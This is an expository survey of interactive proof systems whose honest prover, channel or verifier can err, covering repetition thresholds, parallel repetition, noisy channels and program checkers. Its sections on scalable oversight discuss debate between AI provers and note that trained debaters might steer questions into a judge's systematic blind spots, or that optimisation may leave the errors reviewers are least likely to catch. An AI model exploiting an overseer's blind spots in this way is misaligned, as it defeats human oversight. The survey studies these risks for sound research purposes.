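# Interactive proofs when the honest prover makes mistakes

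## What a proof system promises, and what an honest error breaks

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker party, the verifier, that a claim is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and cannot redo its work, but it can ask randomly chosen questions and reject the claim when an answer fails a check. Babai and, in separate work, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985 within complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Researchers have since applied it to rented computing power, quantum computers and the supervision of artificial intelligence. The provers in these settings are real machines, which make mistakes, but the textbook definitions assume that a prover trying to follow the protocol succeeds.

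*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its points and sends the result, and the prover has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either graph, so any prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2, and passes twenty independent rounds with probability of about one in a million.

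Two guarantees define such a system. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with probability at least c. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above s. In one round of the graph protocol, c is 1 and s is 1/2. The difference c − s is called the gap. Broadbent and Nevin (2025) note in *Noise-Robustness for Delegated Quantum Computation in the Circuit Model* that the exact values of c and s hardly matter as long as the gap is not vanishingly small, because repetition can then push c towards 1 and s towards 0.

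Soundness applies to all provers, while completeness applies only to the prover that does everything right. Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, explains a completeness probability c below 1 as an allowance for unlucky coin tosses. These are the verifier's tosses, not mistakes by the prover. Many designers require perfect completeness (c = 1), which in theory does not reduce the power of interactive proofs (*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra*, 2014).

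### Relatives of the interactive proof

In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover writes the whole proof in a special format, and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places. Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically checkable proofs*, explains that these random checks can expose an error if the format is chosen carefully. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, illustrate this with a single AND gate, which should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. They use the inputs and output to build a parabola that is zero everywhere if the gate worked correctly. If the inputs are 1 and 1 but the output is 0, the parabola becomes t² − t, which is zero only at t = 0 and t = 1. A verifier that evaluates it at a random whole number from 0 to 999 therefore misses the error with probability 2/1000. The idea extends to whole circuits, so the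 verifier can detect a single wrong gate at almost any point it checks.

An argument is a proof system whose soundness holds only against provers with bounded computing time. For example, the prover might send a short cryptographic fingerprint of a long answer, then reveal whichever parts the verifier asks for. A prover with unlimited time could look for a second answer with the same fingerprint and switch between the two.

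A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length) and the verifier does far less work than the prover. Multiplying two m × m matrices the ordinary way takes on the order of m³ steps. In the systems that Walfish and Blumberg survey, checking a product takes only on the order of m² steps, once the verifier has done any set-up.

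Some tasks have no mathematical definition of correctness. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a language model that drafts a long legal contract, where a passage is correct if a competent human would judge it correct. They model the human as an oracle, a black box that the prover and the verifier can both question but not inspect, and want the verifier to ask it very few questions.

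Debate adds a second prover who argues the other side. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge x, and how many below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half in turn, Bob points again, and so on until a single number remains. Apart from adding and subtracting, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

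### A slip costs completeness

Soundness already covers a prover that is merely mistaken. *Verifying computations with state* (Braun, Feldman and colleagues, 2013), which describes a system for checking work done on rented computers, states the two guarantees. If the output is right and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier always accepts. If the output is wrong, the verifier almost certainly rejects, whatever the prover does. Researchers speak of a malicious prover, but the paper explains that maliciousness is "not an accusation but rather a comprehensive model" that also includes harmless malfunctions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise defines soundness against "a mistaken or deceptive prover".

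If an honest prover reaches a false conclusion and defends it in good faith, it convinces the verifier with probability at most s, the same bound that applies to a deliberate liar, so the system still works as intended. An honest error does damage when the conclusion is true but the prover makes a mistake while defending it, because a check fails and the verifier rejects a true claim.

How often this happens depends on the length of the proof. If a prover gets each of 1,000 independent steps right with probability 0.99, and the verifier requires every step to be right, the prover passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. To pass two times out of three, it would have to err on only about one step in 2,500. The published value of c doesn't account for such errors because it describes the protocol's ideal prover. In all 100 test cases that Shu and colleagues assembled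 for language models, the protocol's completeness error is at most 10⁻¹⁰, but this doesn't predict how often a language model acting as the prover will fail.

### Tolerance is what a liar can use

The obvious remedy, a more forgiving verifier, would forgive dishonest provers too, because the verifier cannot tell which provers are honest. In the definition that Chen and colleagues give, the decision to accept depends on the claim, the messages and the verifier's own random bits, not on the prover's intent. If two provers send the same messages, one by accident and the other by design, they get the same verdict, so the verifier excuses the same errors in both.

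This blindness has an advantage. Walfish and Blumberg point out that a verifier which specifies correct behaviour, and rejects everything else, needs no list of the ways a prover might fail. Tolerating some errors, however, helps a liar more than an honest prover, because an honest prover's errors fall on random steps, while a liar can use all the permitted errors on the step that matters.

If the verifier in the calculation above checks only 20 of the 1,000 steps, chosen at random, the honest prover passes with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. But if a single false step is enough to reverse the conclusion, a liar who makes only that one passes 98% of the time. The gap between the honest prover's chance of passing and the liar's has gone from practically nothing to minus 16 percentage points, so acceptance is now slight evidence *against* the claim. Walfish and Blumberg point out that auditing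 in general presupposes frequent errors. The encoding in a PCP was designed to catch rare ones, but it exposes an honest prover's wrong gate as reliably as a forged one.

So the danger of relaxed checks depends on how many false steps a liar needs. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 50 of them do, one false entry could have changed the result, so Bob has to check all 50. If she says 66 and the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her entries are wrong. Bob can then tolerate some honest mistakes by checking only ten entries at random. He would miss all 17 false entries about 4% of the time, while an honest Alice who mislabels one paper in a hundred would pass about 90% of the time.

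### The shapes of honest error

The verifier can also sometimes be less lenient because the prover can correct its own errors. This works best when errors are random and independent, with a small probability at each step. Noise in quantum hardware is often modelled this way, and Broadbent and Nevin summarise it as the probability that an honest prover fails a test round. A prover that errs independently on 1% of steps can do each step three times and take the majority result, which is wrong about 0.03% of the time. This raises its chance of getting 1,000 steps all right from 0.00004 to roughly 0.74, without any change to the verifier's checks.

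That repair fails if the errors are not random. If 1% of the entries in a stored table are corrupted, looking up one of them gives the same wrong answer every time. We can assume only that at most a fraction ε of the answers is wrong, in unknown places and in the worst possible arrangement. Chen and colleagues make this type of assumption about the oracle answers in a computation.

A prover that works in floating-point arithmetic rounds as it goes, so every answer may be slightly off and fail an exact comparison, even though none is badly wrong. The verifier then has to measure the size of the errors rather than count them. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes an arrangement in computer algebra where the prover may calculate partly with approximate numbers and the verifier checks exactly. The prover can avoid rounding, but the computation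 is slower. In Walfish and Blumberg's measurements, multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices took 3.5 milliseconds in floating point and 103 milliseconds with full precision.

Systematic errors recur when the same question is asked again, or are shared by several parties, so asking a second machine is not a reliable check. Walfish and Blumberg observe that replication assumes uncorrelated failures, but that cloud providers often run the same hardware and software throughout. This concern is greater for AI systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training processes may make their outputs more correlated than those of human researchers.

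The worst errors are those an opponent can locate. A judge who is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions will be wrong every time if a debater can steer the argument so that every question falls within that 1%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the possibility that trained debaters might concentrate their questions on a distribution very unlike what people are normally asked. This could happen without anyone intending it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also warns that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch, which is another reason for a verifier to treat honest mistakes and lies the same way.

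### Where an error can enter

The faults listed by Braun and colleagues and by Walfish and Blumberg mostly arise on the prover's side, from bad hardware, platform bugs or misconfiguration. Others arise in the channel, when storage or transmission corrupts the data. The verifier can't tell a corrupted answer from a wrong one, and if the question is corrupted, an honest prover answers a different question from the one the verifier sent. In either case, the protocol remains sound but loses some completeness.

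An error in the oracle has a different effect. If the prover and verifier both consult the human expert, and the expert is wrong about a clause in the contract, they can follow the protocol perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The protocol is still formally sound, but only relative to the expert's answers.

Errors by the verifier can break either guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Neither people nor language models fit that description. According to *Trust but Verify*, a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject sound answers or overlook flawed arguments.

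Debate is the only setting in which a prover's honest error can damage soundness without any relaxation. Under Gutoski's definition for games with two competing provers, a false claim fails because *there exists* an opponent who can defeat it, so the guarantee depends on that opponent playing correctly. Suppose Alice has miscounted the primes in the upper half of the range and Bob mistakenly challenges the lower half. Alice can then tell the truth at every remaining step and still win with a false total.

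## Repeating the protocol and accepting a pass rate

The simplest way to accommodate an honest prover that sometimes fails is to keep every check strict but run the whole protocol many times. The verifier picks a threshold between the soundness error s and the completeness c, runs the protocol n times with fresh random questions, and accepts if the share of passes reaches the threshold. Researchers call this amplification because it turns a small gap between the acceptance probabilities of honest and cheating provers into a large one.

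Here c must be the rate at which the real prover passes a single run on a true claim, mistakes included. Suppose c is 0.9 and a liar passes a single run with probability at most 0.5, as in the graph protocol. Requiring the prover to pass all twenty of twenty runs would still almost always stop the liar, but the honest prover would succeed only 12% of the time.

### How many runs it takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed pass rate is likely to stray from the true one. If each of n independent runs passes with probability p, the observed share exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²), and the same bound holds for falling short by ε. Now put the threshold halfway between s and c. An honest prover fails only if its share drops (c − s)/2 below c, and a liar succeeds only if its share climbs (c − s)/2 above s. Substituting ε = (c − s)/2 shows that each of these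 events has probability at most e^(−n(c − s)²/2). To hold both below a chosen level δ, the verifier needs

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (c − s)².

With c = 0.9, s = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 173 runs and a threshold of 70%, so the prover has to pass at least 122 runs and can fail up to 51.

Each run is still strict, so a prover defending a false claim should expect to fail at least 86 runs and cannot choose to fail only 51. The 51 permitted failures therefore do not help a liar the way tolerating false steps within a single proof would.

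Tolerating an honest prover's mistakes requires more runs. Chen and colleagues, whose ideal prover never fails, use σ parallel copies to reduce the soundness error to 2^(−σ) with σ times the work, so 20 copies would be enough for an error of one in a million. Tolerating a 10% failure rate raises that number to 173. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the honest and cheating provers' pass rates. If the honest prover passed only 55% of runs, the verifier would need 11,053. By contrast, reducing the error from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the number of runs.

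The verifier also needs a rough estimate of c. A theorem about the protocol gives s, but someone has to measure the real prover's pass rate, because it depends on the particular machine. If the true rate is 68% rather than 90%, the 70% threshold will reject the honest prover about three times in four. Misjudging c does not weaken soundness, because the liar's chance of reaching the threshold depends only on s.

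Repetition works best when the prover usually gets through a run. The prover with a 1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps passes about one run in 23,000. If the verifier allowed it 320,000 attempts and accepted on a single pass, its risk of failing them all would be about one in a million. A liar would get the same 320,000 attempts, so keeping its chance of passing below one in a million would require s to be below about three in a trillion. For long computations it is usually better to correct the individual steps.

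A vote can also help when the verifier wants more than a yes-or-no answer. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies protocols in which an untrusted prover helps a verifier find a rule that predicts labels from data. Each run yields a good rule with high probability, but two successful runs may yield different rules. A verifier could combine them by taking the majority prediction on each input, with some loss of accuracy. If a tenth of the rules are worthless and the others are each wrong on at most 2% of inputs, the majority is wrong on at most 4.5%.

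### Runs that are not independent

The calculation treats the runs as independent. For completeness, this means the honest prover's errors in one run should be nearly unrelated to its errors in the next. A prover with an average pass rate of 90% might instead pass every run on nine out of ten true claims and fail every run on the tenth. Repetition cannot correct systematic errors like these, so more runs would not help the prover pass on the tenth claim.

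For soundness, the verifier cannot assume that the runs are independent, because a liar may use any strategy. If the runs happen one after another, the liar can adapt its strategy to the earlier ones. But the soundness bound covers every strategy, including those informed by earlier runs, so the next run passes with probability at most s whatever happened before. The liar is therefore no more likely to reach the threshold than if each run passed independently with probability s.

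Gutoski and Wu (2012), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, note that repeating the protocol sequentially and taking a majority vote also reduces error when two provers compete. They assume that the provers play optimally. If the debaters were fallible, the vote would protect both soundness and completeness, provided that the debater who is right wins more than half the runs and its mistakes are independent from run to run.

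Sequential runs take a long time, because 173 runs of a ten-message protocol require 1,730 messages, one after another. Running them in parallel keeps the number of turns at ten, but the prover then sees the first question of every run before answering any of them, so its answer in one run can depend on the questions in another. Molina (2011), in *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions*, shows that this doesn't help a single prover exchanging ordinary messages, even one with unlimited computing power. For any k, its best chance of passing at least k out of n runs is the same as if it played each run separately.

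Quantum messages change the result. Molina constructs a test that a prover can pass at most 85% of the time. If the prover plays two copies separately, it passes at least one about 98% of the time. If it acts on both together, it can pass exactly one every time. Molina compares this to hedging a bet, because the prover gives up its chance of passing both to be certain of passing one.

A higher threshold limits the damage. Molina proves that a liar's chance of passing at least k of n copies is at most s^k times the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. With 173 runs and a 70% threshold, this bound is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 320 runs and an 80% threshold, the liar's chance of passing and the honest prover's chance of failing are both below one in a million.

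### Provers with limited computing time

When soundness holds only against provers with bounded computing time, a proof that repetition works has to turn any successful attack on many runs into a successful attack on one. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, 2008) gave the first such proof for parallel challenges with a threshold. Its main example is the CAPTCHA, a distorted text that people are supposed to read more reliably than programs. People still fail some of these puzzles, so a website that demanded a perfect score on a long series would reject nearly everyone.

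Suppose every efficient attacker fails a single challenge with probability at least f. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that, for any γ between 0 and 1, an attacker with somewhat less time makes fewer than (1 − γ)fn mistakes on n challenges with probability at most

(100/γf) · e^(−γ²fn/40).

The proof turns an attacker that beats the threshold on n challenges into a solver for a single challenge. The solver hides the real challenge among n − 1 others, whose answers it knows because it generated them. The fewer mistakes the attacker makes on those, the more likely the solver is to accept the attacker's answer to the real one.

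In the running example f is 0.5, and γ is 0.4 because the threshold allows failures in 30% of runs. The formula then requires about 10,000 challenges to hold the attacker's chance of passing to one in a million, compared with 173 under Hoeffding's inequality. Most of the difference comes from the 40 in the exponent. Jutla (2009) reduced the number to about 690 with a sharper analysis in *Almost Optimal Bounds for Direct Product Threshold Theorem*.

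These theorems concern a single challenge and response. With more messages, parallel repetition can fail completely. In *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, Huang and Kalai (2025) describe a result of Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor: for any number of copies fixed in advance, there is a four-message argument whose soundness error stays the same when that many copies are run in parallel. Pietrzak and Wikström later constructed a single argument whose error stays above a fixed level for any polynomial number of copies. In the arguments of Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, the cheating prover uses the verifier's messages from one copy to cheat in another. This requires messages that contain something the prover could not have produced itself. If the verifier sends only coin tosses, this attack fails, and Huang and Kalai prove that threshold repetition then works even against cheating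 provers with quantum computers.

*Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (Brakerski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the remaining protocols by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The verifier encrypts its messages, and the honest prover computes encrypted replies. A cheating prover's chance of reaching any threshold is then the same as with independent runs, apart from a negligible amount, and it does not grow with the number of messages. The 173 runs are therefore enough here too, but the honest prover must do all its work on encrypted data.

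### Making completeness perfect

*On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (Fürer, Goldreich and colleagues, 1989) proves that any interactive proof with imperfect completeness can be converted into one in which the honest prover always succeeds. This appears to make thresholds unnecessary.

Suppose the verifier's messages consist of k coin tosses. On a true claim, the honest prover wins on all but a small fraction ε of the possible toss sequences. In the new protocol, the prover first sends k strings of k bits each, and the two parties play k linked copies of the original protocol. The verifier tosses its coins only once and uses the same tosses in every copy, inverting them wherever that copy's string contains a 1. It accepts if the prover wins at least one copy.

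If the prover chose its strings at random, a given sequence of tosses would be unlucky in all k copies with probability ε^k. There are 2^k sequences, so the probability that at least one of them is unlucky in every copy is at most (2ε)^k. Fürer and colleagues first use repetition and a majority vote to bring ε below 1/(3k), which makes this bound tiny. Some choice of strings must therefore work for every sequence, and a prover with unlimited power can find it. A cheating prover succeeds in each copy with probability at most ε, so it succeeds in at least one with probability below 1/3.

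The theorem removes failures caused by the verifier's coins, but not those caused by a fallible prover. Fürer and colleagues assume the honest prover is optimal and deterministic, so each sequence of tosses either always wins or always loses. If the prover sometimes sends a wrong message at random, a sequence that should win may lose, and no choice of strings can guarantee success. The initial majority vote tolerates some random slips, but it would do so without the rest of the construction.

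The conversion also gives the prover more work. The prover must find strings that cover every possible sequence of tosses and then play k copies at once. Fürer and colleagues observe that almost any set of strings works, so the prover could send random ones instead of searching, but completeness would then be only nearly perfect, which the majority vote had already achieved. Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, argues that the extra work is unavoidable for a general conversion that treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes. This is a serious drawback for doubly efficient protocols, whose honest prover has limited time.

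Later versions have similar requirements. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) extends the conversion to cheating provers with bounded computing time, again with a deterministic strategy for the honest prover. For written proofs, *Imperfect Gaps in Gap-ETH and PCPs* (2019) adds a circuit that takes the results of the verifier's possible checks as input and raises the proportion of passes layer by layer. The prover must write down the value of every gate as well as the original proof, so a prover that errs on a fixed share of what it writes would make more mistakes.

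### Errors on the line

Even if the prover makes no mistakes, its messages may be corrupted on the way to the verifier. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) consider a trustworthy, all-powerful prover whose line to the verifier is controlled by an adversary. The adversary can block or alter messages, but a small share gets through intact. If that share is 1%, a verifier that asks the same question 1,375 times will almost certainly receive at least one correct answer. However, the verifier cannot tell which answers are correct, and a majority vote would favour the adversary.

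The solution is to test the conflicting answers against each other. Feige and colleagues start with a simpler case, in which the verifier consults two oracles and knows only that at least one is honest. The verifier asks which player can force a win in a long game. If the oracles disagree, each plays the side it said would win, and the honest one wins because it chose the winning side and plays perfectly. They compare the verifier to a judge with little time who listens to two lawyers, and the method closely resembles debate.

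Because the verifier on a noisy line cannot tell which messages come from the same source, it keeps a grid of game positions rather than pairing off two players. Correct replies from the true prover ensure that the grid always contains a row or column whose positions all have the same winner as the original game. The grid stays small enough for the verifier to handle, and the verifier learns that winner from how play ends. The method works for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the verifier does not need to ask random questions.

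The verifier can't distinguish an honest prover that gives random wrong answers 99% of the time from a channel that garbles 99% of messages, so the method tolerates a high rate of honest error. But it requires some of the answers to be right, and it offers no protection if the only prover is dishonest.

Bishop and Dodis, in *Interactive Coding for Interactive Proofs*, do not assume that the prover is honest. Noise can then harm only completeness, because a cheating prover helped by an adversarial channel can do nothing that a cheating prover could not do alone. The ordinary soundness bound therefore already covers both cases.

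An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to a message for the receiver to repair a limited number of errors. Encoding each message separately protects a protocol against only a little noise, because an adversary can concentrate all its errors on one message. If a protocol has 1,000 messages of equal length, corrupting 0.1% of the traffic is enough to destroy one of them completely. *Coding for Interactive Communication* (Gelles, 2015) gives the example of two people playing chess by telephone. One says "B2 to B4", the other hears "D2 to D4", and from then on their boards no longer match.

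A better method has the parties compare short fingerprints of their records of the conversation after each exchange. If the fingerprints differ, the parties delete the latest round and repeat it. A lying prover could exploit this by falsely claiming a transmission error to withdraw an answer after seeing the next question. Bishop and Dodis therefore make the verifier choose a new random question whenever the conversation steps back, and they limit each party to U steps back.

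A lying prover can still step back to wait for an easier question. A protocol of r rounds has at most 2^(r+4U) possible patterns of stepping back, so stepping back raises the liar's chance of success by at most that factor. Bishop and Dodis compensate by running r + 4U + 1 copies of the original protocol in parallel, which keeps the soundness error to at most 1/2 even after this increase. In their sample settings U is half of r, so a protocol of 100 rounds needs about 300 copies. The resulting protocol tolerates corruption of a fixed fraction of all traffic, however long the conversation.

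Further repetition and a majority vote reduce the remaining error, even though the noise is not independent across copies. An adversary could concentrate the noise on some copies, but if the average noise per copy is at most a tenth of what each copy can withstand, it can overload at most a tenth of them. For the majority to be wrong, at least 40% of the copies would then have to fail without being overloaded. Each has at most a one-in-three chance of doing so, so this is very unlikely with enough copies.

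The fingerprints do not reveal the prover's own mistakes, because a wrong answer that arrives intact appears in both records. But either party may step back at any time, so a prover that notices its mistake could withdraw the answer and receive a new question. The soundness calculation already allows for this.

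## Checking and correcting programs that are wrong on some inputs or slightly wrong on all

A computer program with a bug is one of the simplest fallible provers. Its errors are usually systematic, so rerunning it on the same input and taking a majority vote doesn't help. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and several collaborators found ways to get reliable answers from such programs by running them on other inputs and using the outputs either to detect the mistake or to work out the right answer.

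### Program checkers

Blum and Sampath Kannan defined program checkers in 1989. A checker receives a program P, which is supposed to compute a function f, and one input x. If P is correct on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If P(x) is wrong, it must almost always reject, whatever P does on other inputs. These two requirements are completeness and soundness, with the program as the prover. If P(x) is right but P errs elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject.

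Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication, from the 1970s, meets this definition. Given two m × m matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the checker picks a vector r whose entries are random zeros and ones. It computes A(Br) and compares the result with Cr. This takes about 3m² multiplications of numbers, instead of the m³ needed to compute AB directly. If C is right, the two vectors always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Switching the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the ith entry of Dr, so at most one of the two choices makes it zero. One run therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, like one round of the graph protocol.

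The test is just as likely to detect an honest mistake as a deliberate one. If a program gets one of a million entries wrong, twenty runs of the test will almost certainly reject the whole product.

An interactive proof also yields a program checker if its honest prover only has to answer questions about f itself. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) uses this to check programs that compute the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is the sum of the products formed by every possible choice of one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. It is the determinant without the minus signs, but appears to be far harder to compute. The verifier reduces a claim about one permanent to claims about permanents of smaller matrices, until it reaches a single number. With the program P as prover, the verifier concludes either that P's answer for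 this matrix is right or that P gets the permanent of some matrix wrong, possibly a different one.

For a 10 × 10 matrix, the verifier may need the program to compute nearly 400 permanents. A program with a 1% chance of getting each one wrong would pass only about one time in fifty, even if its answer for the original matrix was correct. A failed check would correctly indicate a bug, but it would be little help to someone who needs the permanent.

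### Correcting a linear function

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to recover correct answers from a program that is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their method, which is simplest for linear functions, those with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). To find f(x), the self-corrector picks a random r, runs the program on x + r and r, and subtracts the second output from the first.

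Suppose the program should multiply by 7 modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but is always wrong on x = 12. With r = 55, the corrector runs the program on x + r = 67 and r = 55 and gets 69 and 85. Subtracting gives 69 − 85 = −16, which is 84 modulo 100, the correct value of 7 × 12.

If the program errs on a fraction δ of inputs, each of the two answers is wrong with probability δ, because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. A trial therefore fails with probability at most 2δ, even for an x that the program always gets wrong. The corrector repeats this with fresh values of r and returns the most common result. If δ is 1%, nine trials reduce the risk of a wrong result to below one in a million. The guarantee no longer holds once δ reaches 1/4, because half the trials could then fail.

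The program's errors can stay the same from trial to trial and fall on the worst possible inputs, like corrupted entries in a stored table. The trials are still independent because the corrector makes its random choices independently. If both factors of a modular product can vary, the corrector splits each at random and needs four answers per trial. Warmbrand gives a version that tolerates errors on 1/16 of inputs, so each trial succeeds with probability at least 3/4. This version needs 166 trials to reduce the risk of error to one in a million.

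### The linearity test

Before relying on the corrector, a user needs some evidence that δ is small, but cannot get it by comparing P with f, which is unknown. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld instead check the program's outputs against each other, by picking random x and y and testing whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) describes this as perhaps the earliest property test. A property test looks at a few values of a function to tell whether the function has some property or is far from having it.

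A linear program always passes the test, and one that differs from a linear function on a fraction δ of inputs fails with probability at most 3δ. The converse, that a program which nearly always passes agrees with some linear function on most inputs, is harder to show. Kiwi, Magniez and Santha, in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, outline a proof by Coppersmith. For each input u, let g(u) be the most common value of P(u + v) − P(v) over all v, which is what the self-corrector would return after unlimited trials. If P rarely fails the test, an overwhelming majority of the v give this value, which implies that g is linear. The function g is also close to P, because wherever P(u) and g(u) differ, at least half of all v make the test fail. A program that fails on a fraction η of pairs therefore differs from g on at most a fraction 2η of inputs.

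P can pass the test and still compute the wrong linear function. A program that always returns zero, for example, passes every time. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore also test neighbouring inputs. If P is supposed to compute the remainder of x after division by R, adding 1 to x must add 1 to the answer, modulo R.

For modular multiplication, their tester almost always accepts a program that errs on at most 1/864 of inputs and almost always rejects one that errs on at least 1/16. It has no guarantee for error rates in between. To keep the risk of a wrong verdict below one in a million, it runs the linearity test about 17,500 times and rejects if more than 1/144 of the runs fail. A program that errs on 1% of inputs is easy to correct, but it might fail 3% of those runs, and the tester would then reject it. The gap between 1/864 and 1/16 therefore weakens completeness but not soundness.

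Except for the permanent checker, all this assumes that the program is a fixed function. A prover with memory could answer correctly during the test and incorrectly afterwards. The permanent checker still works against such a prover because the soundness of an interactive proof covers provers that adapt. A written proof is fixed, like a program, and the linearity test is used again in PCPs. It is safe to put a self-corrector between an untrusted prover and a strict verifier. The prover and self-corrector together are another prover, so the same soundness bound applies, and the self-corrector fixes an honest prover's mistakes before they reach the verifier.

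### Correcting the permanent

Richard Lipton showed how to correct a faulty program for the permanent, which is a polynomial of degree n in the entries of an n × n matrix. The arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than n + 1. To find the permanent of a matrix M, the corrector picks a random matrix X. Along the line M + tX, the permanent is a polynomial q(t) of degree at most n, so any n + 1 of its values determine it. The corrector uses the program to compute q(1) through q(n + 1), reconstructs the polynomial and evaluates q(0), which is the permanent of M.

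The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If the random matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), adding t times it to the original gives matrices with permanents 21, 36 and 55 at t = 1, 2 and 3. Any polynomial q of degree 2 satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), so these three values give the original permanent, 63 − 108 + 55 = 10, without running the program on that matrix.

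Each matrix in the query is uniformly random, whatever M is. *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16* (Zhao, 2007) shows that if the program errs on less than 1/(3n + 3) of all matrices, the n + 1 answers are all correct with probability above 2/3. A majority vote over repeated trials then raises the probability of a correct result. This allows an error rate of 3% for 10 × 10 matrices but only 0.33% for 100 × 100. Later correctors query more than n + 1 points and look for a polynomial that fits enough of the answers. *Testing Permanent Oracles* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues) cites results that start from a program that is right on only a small share of matrices, provided that the prime is large and the share shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of n.

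Lund and colleagues write that the papers by Lipton and by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld inspired their interactive proof for the permanent. Adi Shamir soon extended their technique to every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Which functions allow this

Both correctors rely on random self-reducibility. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow call a function f random self-reducible if f(x) can be computed efficiently from the values of f at random points y₁, …, y_k, where the distribution of each point depends only on the length of x. No single point reveals anything else about x, so a program's errors cannot be concentrated on the points used to compute f(x) for a particular x.

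Linear functions and low-degree polynomials over finite fields have this property, but many other functions probably don't. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that if any of them had a random self-reduction that picks all its questions in advance, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely.

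The missing structure can be added, because every function from n-bit strings to single bits extends to a polynomial of degree at most n over a larger field, and Lipton's method can correct errors in computing that polynomial. But the program then has to compute the polynomial at points where the original function is undefined. The general formula sums 2ⁿ terms, so an honest prover that can solve the original problem may be unable to compute the polynomial. A question about a clause in a legal contract has no obvious extension of this kind.

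Even for a function with the right structure, the program must do well on *uniformly random* inputs. For example, a program for permanents might handle only matrices that are mostly zeros, because those are the ones its users have. Lipton's corrector would run it only on random matrices, which have hardly any zeros, so the corrected program might give wrong answers even on the matrices the original handled.

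### Slightly wrong everywhere

Programs with rounding errors need a different test. Suppose P divides a whole number by three and rounds to the nearest whole number, so it is never off by more than 1/3. The exact linearity test fails for x = y = 4, because P(4) + P(4) = 2 but P(8) = 3, and it fails for two in nine of all pairs. No linear function agrees with P on more than about a third of a long range of inputs.

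The relaxed test asks only that

|f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε.

The rounding program always passes with ε = 1. Any program whose answers are all within ε/3 of a linear function also always passes, because the test involves three answers.

Stanisław Ulam asked how far from linear a function could be if it passes the test for every x and y, and in 1941 Donald Hyers proved that such a function is always within ε of an exactly linear one. Setting y = x in the test and halving shows that f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). Applying the same step to 2x and halving again shows that f(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of f(2x)/2, and so on. These differences add up to at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε, so the sequence f(2ᵐx)/2ᵐ converges to a limit T(x) within ε of f(x). T is exactly linear because the permitted error, divided by 2ᵐ, tends to zero.

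Results like this are called stability theorems. Hyers's version requires inputs that can be doubled indefinitely, which a computer's limited range of numbers doesn't allow. For functions on the whole numbers from −2n to 2n, Kiwi and colleagues prove that if f passes the test for all x and y between −n and n, then f is within 2ε of a linear function on that smaller range.

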